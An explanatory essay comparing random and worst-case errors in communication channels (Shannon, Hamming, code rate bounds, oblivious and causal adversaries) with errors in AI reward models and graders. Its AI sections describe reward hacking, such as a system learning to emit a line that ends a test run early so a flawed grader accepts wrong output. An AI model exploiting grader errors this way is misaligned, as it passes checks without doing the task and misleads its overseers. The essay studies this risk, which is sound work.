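# Random and worst-case errors in value specifications: does optimization act like an adversary?

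## Background: messages, errors and who chooses them

Information theory is the mathematical study of how to store and send messages using imperfect equipment. It has two standard models of error. In the first, random noise causes errors with known probabilities. In the second, an adversary puts errors where they do the most damage, and the sender can rely only on a limit to their number. A sender can reliably transmit much less information against an adversary than against random noise, even when both cause the same number of errors.

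A similar choice of model comes up in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train AI systems against scores, tests and written instructions that only approximate what they want and are wrong in places. Many encouraging results about learning from imperfect scores assume that the mistakes fall at random. Those results may not apply once a long training run has pushed a capable system hard towards high scores.

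### Two models of a noisy channel

A channel is anything that carries a message and may alter it on the way, such as a telephone line, a radio band, or a disk read years after it was written. Suppose the message is a string of bits (0s and 1s). A code is a rule, known to sender and receiver, for turning the message into the bits sent through the channel, usually with extra bits that let the receiver detect and correct errors. A simple code repeats every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. Its rate, the number of message bits per bit sent, is one third.

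Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats noise as a random variable with a known probability distribution. In one of its examples, a source sends 1,000 bits a second and the channel flips one bit in a hundred on average. The transmission rate is 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong and would need another 81 bits a second to correct them. Repeating each bit reduces errors, but driving the error rate to zero this way also drives the transmission rate to zero. Shannon proved that other codes avoid this loss. A noisy channel has a capacity, which is 919 bits a second in his example. At any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and at any rate above it, no code does.

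Two years later Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, addressed a more practical problem. Two relay computers that Bell Labs had built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, with 8,900 relays between them, had two or three relay failures a day, and when the machines ran unattended at night a failure often stopped the calculation. Hamming wanted a guarantee for every block of digits. His seven-digit code holds four message digits and three check digits. Each check digit makes the number of 1s even over a particular group of positions, and he picked the groups so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the wrong digit in binary. If the fifth digit flips, the checks read 101, which is five. This works because any two valid blocks differ in at least three places, so a block with one wrong digit is still closer to the original than to any other valid block.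 It makes no difference which digit flipped, or why. If two digits are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the receiver changes the block to a valid one that the sender never sent.

Hamming was mainly concerned with relay errors, although he mentioned protection against jamming as a use for his codes. Later theorists kept his limit on the number of errors but assumed that an opponent chose where to put them. In this model, called an adversarial channel, the opponent knows both the code and the message and can corrupt any of the transmitted symbols, up to a fixed fraction.

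The threefold repetition code illustrates the difference between random and worst-case errors. If 1,000 message bits are sent as 3,000 bits over a channel that flips one bit in a hundred, about thirty bits flip. When the flips are random, two seldom hit the same triple, and the receiver gets an average of 0.3 message bits wrong, so most messages arrive intact. An adversary with thirty flips can put two in each of fifteen triples and cause fifteen wrong message bits every time.

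Better codes narrow the gap between random and worst-case errors but do not close it. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, note that once an adversary may corrupt a quarter of the bits, the achievable rate falls to zero, while a channel with random errors at the same frequency still has positive capacity. They also point out that codes built for one kind of noise tend to fail when the noise changes. Even without an adversary, some codes that work very well against independent flips fail badly against bursts, where the errors come in long runs. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2024), in *Codes for Adversaries*, suggest that for several communication systems the average-case view may be too optimistic and the worst-case view too pessimistic, and they study models in between.

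### Intended values and proxies

The intended value, V, is what the people who build an AI system want from it, such as working code or truthful answers. They can rarely give the system V, so they supply a proxy, U, for it to optimize instead, such as a reward, a score or a written specification. The letters follow Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on what happens when a powerful system optimizes U. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), which models human feedback as a communication channel of limited capacity, instead uses U for what people truly want. In channel terms, V is the message sent and U is the message received.

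A grader is whatever assigns the proxy score. It may be a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer), a test suite, a program that compares answers with a key, or a language model acting as judge. A false negative is a correct output that the grader rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and may reject "0.5" when the key reads "1/2". A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes code that passes every available test but fails on inputs the tests omit.

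These errors matter at two moments. The first is when people write the specification. A tired rater may prefer the worse of two answers, someone may word a rule carelessly, or an answer key may contain a mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers from faulty checkers and treats the wrong answers as harder to fix, since engineers can often repair a checker. Nothing is searching for the specification's weak spots at this stage, so random noise is a reasonable first approximation of these errors. But raters share habits and misunderstandings, and the same paper describes real-world noise as often systematic.

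The other moment is when the system uses the specification. An error in U does no harm until the system produces an output that U scores wrongly, and the system chooses its outputs by searching for high U.

Suppose one output in a hundred is correct, and a grader accepts every correct output and, by chance, one in a hundred of the wrong ones. The grader is right about 99% of outputs. But a user who draws outputs until the grader accepts one will get a wrong output about half the time, even though the grader's errors are random. This happens because there are so many more wrong outputs to begin with.

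Now suppose the rate is still one percent, but the wrongly accepted outputs have something in common, such as a line of code that ends the test run early. An audit of ordinary outputs would show the same accuracy as before. But a system that learns from this grader's verdicts can learn to write that line every time, and then nearly everything the grader accepts is wrong.

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given whether the output is correct, it does not depend on anything else about the output. They call it systematic if it depends on some other property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable when the system can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it. An exploitable error need not be common at the start.

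### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard a procedure searches or selects for a high proxy score. The simplest procedure is best-of-n, which draws n candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest U. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates its effect with draws from a standard normal distribution. A single draw exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does. So an event too rare to worry about in a single draw becomes the expected result of a long enough search, whether or not anyone means harm.

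Garrabrant's second example concerns small errors in the target. A search draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the pick is near 0 or near 1 about equally often, and picking the number furthest from 0.501 instead gives almost the same spread of results. With an enormous supply of numbers, the one furthest from 0.499 is next to 1, and the one furthest from 0.501 is next to 0. A difference of 0.002 between U and V therefore hardly affects a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one.

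Reinforcement learning applies pressure by changing the system itself. The system produces outputs, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Each round starts from the system as altered by the previous one, so reinforcement learning can gradually reach outputs that the original system would almost never have produced. Best-of-n can pick only from outputs that the original system already produces occasionally. Reinforcement learning is therefore more worrying than best-of-n if the grader was checked only on ordinary outputs.

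Researchers often measure how far a system has moved by KL divergence, which compares its new distribution of outputs with the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and about 10 for 60,000 (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same graders. To measure V as well as U, they used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized a small model's score harder, the large model's score first rose and later fell. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the measure is misleading for comparing procedures, though it is useful for following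 a single one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat KL divergence as a budget and ask how large a budget a given amount of human preference data can support.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. The examples about answer length come from Gao and colleagues.

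- Regressional: selecting for a high U also selects for the noise that separates U from V, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests (statisticians know a close relative as the optimizer's curse).
- Extremal: optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between U and V no longer holds, as when a reward model has learned that longer answers are better and training goes on to produce absurdly long ones.
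- Causal: U and V go together without U bringing V about, as when informative answers happen to be long and padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the choice of measure so that selecting for a high U serves those goals.

Regressional failure occurs with any imperfect measure and is the mildest kind. If the noise is independent and well behaved, V still rises with U on average, but by less than U does. Gao and colleagues saw V fall, which such noise cannot explain, and they attributed most of the fall to the extremal mechanism. They did not expect to see the adversarial mechanism because they judged the language models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warned against extrapolating their curves to models that could.

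In this classification, an adversary must have different goals from the designers, and a system that only maximizes U does not obviously qualify. In Yudkowsky's example, a genie finds the loophole in a wish without malice, because very high values of U are disproportionately found where U overstates V. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) similarly distinguishes exploitation that an attacker elicits with hostile inputs from exploitation that emerges from optimization itself. Neither source shows how bad the resulting errors are. An optimizer with no hostile aim might still produce errors as damaging as those an enemy would choose, or errors between random and worst-case, like bursts on a telephone line.

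### What could settle the question

A reliability guarantee for random errors doesn't cover errors that something has selected. Whether it applies to an optimizer therefore depends on which kind of error the optimizer produces, and no single body of work is enough to answer that.

Theorems about channels determine or bound how much rate a sender loses when errors become worst-case, and they identify what information an adversary controlling the channel needs to cause that loss. The comparison with value specifications is limited because a sender designs a code with redundancy in the right places, while most reward functions aren't designed this way. Theorems about learning from corrupted labels and rewards apply mainly to how a specification is made. Theorems about optimizing a flawed proxy apply to how a specification is used, but they have to assume something about the gap between U and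 V at extreme scores, where there is least data.

Experimenters can plant the errors directly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports training small language models with a checker that flipped verdicts at random in some runs and, in others, made systematic errors tied to features of the output, such as its format or language. Comparing these runs isolates the effect of the kind of error. Planted errors can't show how often real graders make exploitable ones, which requires audits of graders in use. Even these audits leave a gap. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, while a grader used in training faces outputs that change as the system learns.

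Developers also can't rely on watching the training run to find problems. Moya and colleagues proved that if a grader accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, the complete record of prompts, outputs and verdicts is statistically the same as it would be if every accepted answer were correct. So evidence of damage has to come from a source other than the grader.

The remaining dispute is over the word "adversary", and measurements settle only part of it. People who agree on every error rate may still disagree about whether to plan for the worst case, because that also depends on how much optimization pressure they expect later systems to apply and how bad a failure would be.

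## Theorems on channels: the cost of worst-case errors

Suppose a sender transmits each of ten bits k times, where k is odd. The receiver decodes each bit by majority vote. The channel flips 10% of the block, or k of the 10k transmitted bits.

If each transmitted bit flips independently with probability 0.1, repetition works well. With three copies, the majority vote is wrong when the channel flips two or three of them, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Five copies reduce this to 0.9%, and eleven to 0.03%. The chance that all ten bits are decoded correctly rises from 75% with three copies to 99.7% with eleven.

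An adversary with the same k flips needs only (k + 1)/2 of them to reverse the vote on any one message bit, which is two flips with three copies and 51 with 101 copies. The receiver always gets that bit wrong, because the number of flips the adversary has grows in proportion to the length of the block. On a message of 1,000 bits, an adversary flipping the same 10% can reverse 150 message bits with three copies and 198 with 101 copies, so extra copies make things slightly worse.

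The same arithmetic applies to people labelling data. Suppose k raters judge each of ten comparisons and 10% of the judgements are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, majority voting removes them with enough raters. But if misleading wording causes most raters to misread the same comparison, the vote on it will be wrong however many raters are added, even if nobody intended to mislead them.

Repetition is a poor code, though, and a better one of the same length corrects any errors this adversary can make. Three copies of ten bits take 30 transmitted bits, of which the adversary may flip three. A counting argument, given below, shows that one can choose at least 1,398 strings of 30 bits so that any two differ in at least seven places. Ten bits make 1,024 possible messages, so each message can have its own string, and after any three flips the received string is still closest to the right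 one. Part of the damage in the example therefore comes from the code, and the interesting quantity is the damage that remains with the best possible code. Theorists know this quantity exactly for random noise, but only within a range for worst-case errors.

### Random noise

The standard model of random flips is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit independently with probability p. Its capacity depends on the binary entropy function,

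H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 and reaches 1 when p is one half. For present purposes H(p) is a way of counting. In a long block of n bits, there are roughly 2^(nH(p)) ways to place pn flips. The receiver has to work out which of these happened, which uses up H(p) bits of information for every bit sent, and the capacity is what is left: 1 − H(p). In Shannon's example with p = 0.01, H(p) is about 0.081, which gives the 81 bits a second that the receiver lacks. At p = 0.1 the capacity is 0.531.

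To prove that codes can get this close, Shannon chose the codewords (the strings that stand for messages) by coin flips and showed that the average code chosen this way works, so at least one must, though the proof doesn't identify which. Take a block of 10,000 bits with p = 0.1 and a rate of 0.45, which means 2^4500 codewords. The channel flips about 1,000 bits, and it flips more than 1,100 in fewer than one block in a thousand. So the receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received string in at most 1,100 places, and the one that was sent nearly always does. When it does, decoding can fail only if another codeword is also that close. About 2^5000 of the 2^10000 possible strings are, so a codeword picked by coin flips is among them with probability about 2^−5000. With 2^4500 codewords, the expected number of wrong codewords that close is about 2^−500.

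The same calculation works at any rate below 1 − H(p) if the block is long enough. Above that rate no code is reliable, because each codeword has about 2^(nH(p)) likely received strings and the space is too small to keep these sets separate. Decoding the random code in the example by searching through 2^4500 codewords is infeasible, but Guruswami and Smith point out that engineers can also approach capacity with concatenated codes, which nest one code inside another and have fast decoders.

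### Why worst-case errors are harder

The random code above easily corrects 1,000 random flips, but an adversary can defeat it with about 640. Among the 2^4500 codewords, the one nearest to the transmitted codeword typically differs from it in about 1,270 places. If an adversary flips 640 of those places, the received string is closer to the wrong codeword. Random noise flips only about a tenth of them, or 127, and would need to flip more than 635 to cause the same mistake.

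A code can correct every pattern of pn errors exactly when every two codewords differ in more than 2pn places. If two codewords differ in 2pn places or fewer, the adversary can flip half of those places, and the receiver can't tell which codeword was sent. With more than 2pn differences between every pair, the received string is always closer to the codeword that was sent than to any other. Finding the largest code that survives the adversary therefore means finding the largest set of strings in which every pair differs in more than 2pn places.

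This packing picture also gives a simple upper bound on the rate. Suppose each codeword is surrounded by a ball containing all the strings within pn places of it. In a code that corrects every pattern of up to pn errors, the balls can't overlap, so there are at most about 2^(n(1 − H(p))) codewords. The upper bound on the rate is therefore 1 − H(p), which is also Shannon's capacity. Shannon's codes get close to this rate by letting the balls overlap in regions where random noise almost never moves a codeword. These overlaps rarely cause decoding failures when errors are random, but an adversary can choose errors that move every received string into one. *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) makes the same distinction: a code can fail on rare error patterns of a given size while almost always correcting random errors of that size.

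### Bounds on the worst-case rate

In the 1950s Gilbert and Varshamov found a lower bound on the number of codewords that a simple procedure can guarantee. The procedure takes any string as the first codeword, crosses out every string within 2pn places of it, and repeats with any remaining string until none are left. Each pick removes at most about 2^(nH(2p)) strings, so the procedure yields at least 2^(n(1 − H(2p))) codewords, a rate of 1 − H(2p). In the 30-bit example each pick removes at most 768,212 of 1,073,741,824 strings, which gives the figure of 1,398 codewords.

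The formula 1 − H(2p) is also the capacity of a binary symmetric channel with flip probability 2p. A designer can therefore protect against worst-case errors in a fraction p of the bits at the capacity for random errors that are twice as common. This rate is a lower bound on what is achievable, since better codes might exist.

Plotkin's upper bound explains why the rate falls to zero when a code must correct worst-case errors in a quarter of its bits. Suppose M codewords are the rows of a table. If a of them have a 1 in a given column, then a(M − a) pairs of rows differ there, which is at most M²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the average pair differs in at most a fraction M/(2(M − 1)) of the columns, which is barely more than half when M is large. But correcting a quarter of the bits requires every pair to differ in more than half of the columns. With 1,000 columns, this limits the code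 to 501 codewords, or less than nine bits of message. Doubling the block to 2,000 bits adds only about one more bit of message, so the rate tends to zero as blocks get longer.

Once p exceeds 1/4, even that slow growth stops. At p = 0.3, the same inequality allows at most five codewords, however long the block is. With random flips at the same rate, the capacity is still 0.119 bits per transmitted bit, enough for over a thousand message bits in a block of 10,000.

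Between p = 0 and p = 1/4, the best upper bounds come from a method that Delsarte introduced in 1973. He showed that if you count the pairs of codewords at each distance in any code, certain weighted sums of these counts are never negative. Maximizing the size of a code under these constraints is a linear program (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), and its solution is an upper bound on the size of any code. In 1977 McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch used the method to prove that a code whose codewords are at least δn apart has a rate of at most H(1/2 − √(δ(1 − δ))). At p = 0.1, δ is 0.2, and the bound is H(0.1) = 0.469. A refined version in the same paper gives 0.461.

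Those bounds stood for nearly half a century, until OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and a paper by Alrabiah and Guruswami improved them in August 2026 (Barg, 2026, *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*). OpenAI's results came from an internal model, and their proofs were formalized in the proof checker Lean.

Alrabiah and Guruswami's argument links the random and worst-case models of noise. A large minimum distance protects a code against many kinds of noise, so the code must also work over particular random channels, and the capacity of each one limits its rate. The strongest bounds come from low-capacity channels over which the code must still be decodable. Channels that erase bits give Plotkin's bound, the binary symmetric channel gives another classical bound, and channels whose outputs are quantum states give the 1977 bounds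 and then better ones. A worst-case guarantee lowers the rate so much partly because it covers so many kinds of noise at once.

The OpenAI proof uses Delsarte's method instead. The older spectral proof that Barg retells assigns each codeword a line in a high-dimensional space and bounds how many such lines can fit, while the new one assigns each codeword a whole subspace. Barg shows that the two 2026 formulas for the simpler version of the bound are identical, although their derivations look entirely different.

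OpenAI accurately describes its improvement as exponential, but the upper bound on the rate changes little. At p = 0.1 it went from 0.4614 to 0.4597. In a block of 10,000 bits, this lowers the bound on message length by about 17 bits, which divides the bound on the number of codewords by more than 100,000. That factor grows exponentially with the block length. Also in August, Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026), in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, lowered the same rate bound to 0.4587 by a related method.

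In October, *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (Salmon, 2026) then determined exactly how strong a bound Delsarte's linear program can give. At p = 0.05 the bound is 0.6925, compared with 0.6927 for the best bound of 1977. Salmon also shows that bounds from Alrabiah and Guruswami's criterion can never be stronger than Delsarte's. The Gilbert–Varshamov guarantee at p = 0.05 is 0.531, so these methods can't close most of the gap between the upper bound and the guarantee. Closing it will take either much better codes or a different kind of upper bound.

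### Is the exact rate still unknown?

AI systems settled many famous open problems in 2026, but this one seems to remain open. The most recent evidence is from November, when *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (Yuan and Zhu, 2026) still described the Gilbert–Varshamov bound as the best known asymptotic guarantee for small alphabets, including binary. In July, *Combinatorial Bounds for Codes over Metric Spaces* (2026) listed the existence of exponentially larger codes for such alphabets as an open question. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a complexity theorist's selection of about a hundred groups of results that OpenAI released in October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but nothing on the rate of binary codes.

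Improvements to the lower bound have been too small to change the rate. Jiang and Vardy (2004), in *Asymptotic Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound on the Size of Binary Codes*, increased the guaranteed code size by a factor proportional to the block length n, and Yuan and Zhu extended an improvement of that order to linear codes, in which the sum of two codewords is always another codeword. In a block of 10,000 bits, a factor of 10,000 adds about 13 bits to a message thousands of bits long. Constructions from algebraic geometry do beat the Gilbert-Varshamov bound when the alphabet has 49 or more symbols and that number is a perfect square.

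### How large the gap is

The table compares the capacity under random flips with the range in which the best worst-case rate must lie. The lower end of each range is the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. At p = 0.05 the upper end is Salmon's value, and at p = 0.1 and 0.2 it comes from Gay and colleagues' calculations.

| Fraction of bits flipped, p | Random flips: capacity | Worst-case flips: best possible rate |
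|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.714 | between 0.531 and 0.693 |
| 0.10 | 0.531 | between 0.278 and 0.459 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | between 0.029 and 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 |

The exact rate is uncertain, but the main pattern holds at both ends of the range. When errors are rare, worst-case placement lowers the rate, but a good code still keeps a useful share of the random-error capacity, between 74% and 97% at p = 0.05. That share falls to between 10% and 29% at p = 0.2, and to zero at p = 0.25. These results assume that the receiver must name the one correct message and that the adversary sees everything. Letting the receiver return a short list of candidates, or weakening the adversary, recovers much of the loss.

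The channel theorems assume that the adversary can place errors anywhere but can make at most pn of them. For value specifications, this limit is the assumption that matters most. A grader's measured error rate doesn't set such a limit, because a system can learn to repeat one exploitable error in nearly every output. The theorems isolate the effect of worst-case placement, but an optimizer may also increase the number of errors.

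Lipton (2009), in *Worst Case Complexity*, called random channels "dumb" and all-powerful ones "genius". He doubted that noise from sunspots or reflected signals ever makes a channel genius, but he also thought that real inputs are seldom purely random. Unlike a sunspot, an optimizer searches, but that does not mean it finds the worst error available.

### Erasures

An erasure is a milder kind of damage because the receiver gets a blank in place of each lost bit and so knows which bits are missing. If the channel erases each bit at random with probability p, the capacity is 1 − p. No code can do better, since only that fraction of the bits arrives. Random codes can get arbitrarily close, because at any lower rate the surviving bits almost always match only one codeword.

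If two codewords differ in at most pn places, an adversary that chooses which pn bits to erase can erase all of those places, and the receiver then can't tell the codewords apart. Every pair must therefore differ in more than pn places. That is half the distance needed for flips, so worst-case erasures of a fraction p reduce the achievable rate by exactly as much as worst-case flips of a fraction p/2.

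Plotkin's argument limits the rate to 1 − 2p. If we group the codewords by their first (1 − 2p)n bits, codewords in the same group can differ only in the remaining 2pn places. They must differ in more than half of those, so each group has at most about 2pn members. There are at most 2^(n(1 − 2p)) groups, and they are too small to affect the rate.

Random erasures therefore reduce capacity by p, and worst-case erasures reduce it by at least 2p, even though the receiver knows which symbols were erased. At p = 0.1, the capacity under random erasures is 0.9. For worst-case erasures, Plotkin's upper bound is 0.8 and Salmon's sharper one is 0.693, while a rate of 0.531 is guaranteed to be achievable. At p = 0.5, the capacity is 0.5 under random erasures and zero under worst-case ones.

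Codes can also achieve a higher rate when the locations of the errors are known. With a tenth of the bits damaged in the worst case, the best achievable rate is between 0.531 and 0.693 for erasures and between 0.278 and 0.459 for flips. Developers can similarly replace wrong scores with missing ones by not scoring outputs that a grader can't judge reliably, but only if they can identify those outputs in advance.

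## Theorems on channels: what an adversary must know and be able to do

Hamming's model assumes an adversary that sees the whole transmitted word in advance and has unlimited time to choose its flips, and a receiver that must name the one correct message. Theorists have dropped these assumptions one at a time, while still letting the adversary flip any pn of the n bits. In most of the resulting models, the capacity rises to 1 − H(p), the value for random flips.

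### Accepting a short list

In list decoding, the adversary keeps all its powers, but the receiver may answer with a short list of messages, as long as the correct one is on it. The capacity is then 1 − H(p) for every p below one half.

Shannon's random codes show why. If such a code has a rate below 1 − H(p) by a small amount ε, then for any string the receiver might get, the expected number of codewords within pn places of it is about 2^(−εn), and the probability that L + 1 codewords are all that close is at most about 2^(−ε(L+1)n). There are 2^n such strings, so once ε(L + 1) is greater than 1, it is very unlikely that any of them has more than L codewords that close. At a rate 0.01 below capacity, lists of about 100 messages are therefore enough, however long the messages are.

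An adversary that sees everything can therefore leave the receiver with only a few candidates at these rates. Most of the rate that a sender loses in Hamming's model is lost because the receiver must tell those candidates apart. Guruswami and Smith point out that the receiver can pick the right one with high probability if the sender gives it a little extra information over a separate, noiseless line.

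This is an existence result. Shaltiel and Silbak (2022), in *Error Correcting Codes that Achieve BSC Capacity*, wrote that no explicit binary codes with fast encoding and decoding were yet known to achieve it.

### Adversaries that can't see the transmitted word

An oblivious adversary knows the code and may know the message, but must choose which bits to flip without seeing the transmission. If each message has only one codeword, an adversary that knows the message can look up the codeword, so the restriction has no effect. The sender therefore needs a randomized encoder, which gives each message many codewords and picks one using private random bits that the adversary can't predict. The receiver doesn't need to know these bits in advance. With such an encoder, the capacity is 1 − H(p) for every p below one half.

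Guruswami and Smith prove this by adding a check to a list-decodable code. The sender cuts the message into d blocks, x₁ to x_d, draws a random block r, and computes the tag

r^(d+2) + x₁r + x₂r² + … + x_d r^d

in a finite field. It then encodes the message, r and the tag together. The code is linear, so each wrong candidate on the receiver's list differs from the true one by an amount that depends only on the flips, and the adversary chose the flips before the sender drew r. A wrong candidate passes the check only if r happens to solve a particular equation of degree at most d + 1, which has at most d + 1 solutions. With 99 blocks of 64 bits, the sender adds 128 bits to a message of 6,336, and each wrong candidate passes with a probability of at most 100 in 2^64, or about 5 in 10^18.

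The tag is useless against a full adversary, who reads r in the transmitted word and can look for a wrong candidate whose tag fits. Shaltiel and Silbak note that randomized encoding doesn't raise the capacity in that case.

The oblivious model covers much more than independent flips. The errors may come in bursts or follow any other pattern, and someone who has studied the code may have picked the pattern to do as much harm as possible. The capacity is still the same as for random noise, provided that the errors don't depend on the sender's coin flips.

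### A secret that sender and receiver share

If the sender and receiver share a secret, an adversary who sees the whole transmitted word can do no more harm than random noise. The sender uses the secret to shuffle the bits before transmission, and the receiver uses it to put them back in order. Whichever positions the adversary picks, the errors land at random places after the receiver undoes the shuffle.

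With the threefold repetition code and no shuffling, an adversary who flips 30 of 3,000 bits can corrupt 15 message bits. With shuffling, each of the 435 pairs of flips falls in the same triple with probability 2/2,999, so the expected number of wrong message bits is about 0.29, roughly the same as for random flips.

Shuffling alone isn't enough. If the message contained a single 1, the adversary would see three 1s in the shuffled word and know exactly which bits to attack. So the sender also adds a secret random string to the word, flipping about half the bits, and the receiver removes it. The transmitted word then looks like coin flips whatever the message is.

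A complete shuffle of 10,000 positions takes about 118,000 shared random bits, far more than the message contains, but the sender and receiver don't need a complete shuffle. In *Communication against restricted adversaries*, a lecture on the models between Shannon's and Hamming's, Sarwate (2025) explains that a number of shared bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of positions, is as good as an unlimited supply. The sender and receiver can agree in advance on a modest collection of codes, of which any given attack defeats only a few, and use the secret bits only to pick one.

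### Channels that can imitate a valid message

If the sender and receiver share no secret, an adversary may be able to attack in a different way, by sending a message of its own. Information theorists study this with arbitrarily varying channels, which Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian introduced in 1960. The channel has several possible states, each with its own error probabilities, and the adversary chooses the state for each transmitted symbol. In the standard version, it chooses without seeing the codeword.

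In one channel, the sender and the adversary each input a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets the sum, which is 0, 1 or 2. The adversary can pick a message at random and send its codeword. The receiver then gets the sum of two valid codewords and can't tell which one came from the sender, so any decoding rule is wrong at least about half the time. Sending at a lower rate doesn't help, so the capacity is zero.

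If the sender and receiver share a secret that determines the code, the adversary no longer knows which codewords are valid, and the best it can do is send random bits, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half the time the receiver gets 0 or 2 and knows the sender's bit. Otherwise it gets 1 and learns nothing. This is the same as random erasures with probability one half, so the capacity is 0.5.

A channel on which this attack works is called symmetrizable. Write W(y|x, s) for the probability that the receiver gets y when the sender puts in x and the state is s. The channel is symmetrizable if the adversary has some rule U(s|x) for choosing a state at random, given a symbol x that it is pretending to send, such that

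Σₛ U(s|x′) W(y|x, s) = Σₛ U(s|x) W(y|x′, s)

for all x, x′ and y. The left side describes what the receiver gets when the sender sends x and the adversary imitates x′, and the right side describes the reverse. If they are always equal, the receiver can't separate the two cases.

*A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information* (2017) sets out the two main theorems. Ahlswede proved that if the adversary has no budget limit, the capacity without shared randomness is either zero or equal to the capacity with shared randomness. Ericson, together with Csiszár and Narayan, proved that it is zero only when the channel is symmetrizable. Intermediate values are impossible because very few shared bits are enough. If the sender can get through at any positive rate, it can generate the secret itself and send it first, using a fraction of the block that becomes negligible as the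 block gets longer.

This depends on the adversary not knowing the message. If it knows the message and each message has one codeword, the capacity can be positive but lower than the capacity with shared randomness, according to the survey *Communication with Adversarial Users* (2026). A general formula for that case would also solve Shannon's 1956 problem of finding the highest rate at which a channel can carry messages with no errors.

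An adversary with a budget of flips could use them all on the short opening passage that carries the secret. Guruswami and Smith's efficient code for oblivious adversaries avoids this by breaking the description of the shuffle into small blocks and scattering them at random positions through the word. An adversary that fixed its flips beforehand can't concentrate them on those blocks.

On a channel that flips bits, an oblivious adversary imitates a message by adding that message's codeword to the sender's. This flips about half of the n bits, so the adversary can't do it with a budget below n/2. An adversary that sees each bit needs only about n/4 flips. It considers only the positions where the sender's codeword differs from the one it is imitating, which are about half of them, and flips each of those bits with probability 1/2. The received string is then equally likely to have come from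 either codeword. So an adversary that sees the bits drives the capacity to zero at p = 1/4, where p is the fraction of bits it may flip, while an oblivious one does so only at p = 1/2.

### Adversaries that can't see ahead

A causal adversary sees each bit as the sender transmits it and must decide at once whether to flip it. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries*, found an attack that limits the rate, and Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, found codes that reach the limit. For p up to 1/4 the capacity is the smallest value of

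(1 − 4(p − a)) × [1 − H(a / (1 − 4(p − a)))]

over all a between 0 and p, and beyond 1/4 it is zero.

The formula describes a two-phase attack called "babble-and-push". The adversary makes a·n flips at random in the first part of the block and keeps the other (p − a)·n for the rest. At p = 0.2 with 10,000 bits, it has 2,000 flips, and its best plan is to make 237 of them at random in the first 2,947 bits. The receiver can learn at most about 1,758 bits of the message from that part. If the message is longer, many messages still fit what the receiver has seen. The adversary picks one of them at random and uses the imitation attack on the remaining 7,053 bits, which takes a quarter as many flips, or 1,763. This uses up its flips, and the receiver can't tell the real message from the imitated one. The capacity is therefore 0.176.

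For p below about 0.08, this attack does no better than random flips, because the adversary has too few flips for the second phase to help. A causal adversary is then no worse than random noise. Above that threshold, capacity falls linearly to zero at p = 1/4. In *Capacity and Coding Schemes for Binary Stochastic-Adversarial Channels with Feedback Snooping*, Suresh, Ruzomberka and colleagues found a similar threshold when the channel adds random flips to the adversary's.

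Comparing a causal adversary with a full one shows how much an adversary gains from seeing future symbols. At p = 0.05, the sender can achieve a rate of 0.714 against a causal adversary and at most 0.693 against a full one. At p = 0.2, the rates are 0.176 and at most 0.081.

Seeing the current bit matters even more. If the adversary sees each bit only after a delay of any fixed fraction of the block, however small, the capacity goes back to 1 − H(p). A causal adversary that erases bits reduces the capacity to 1 − 2p, but Dey, Jaggi and colleagues proved in *The benefit of a 1-bit jump-start, and the necessity of stochastic encoding* (2018) that a delay of just one bit restores it to 1 − p, the capacity for random erasures. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' codes show that letting the adversary look a short way ahead makes almost no difference.

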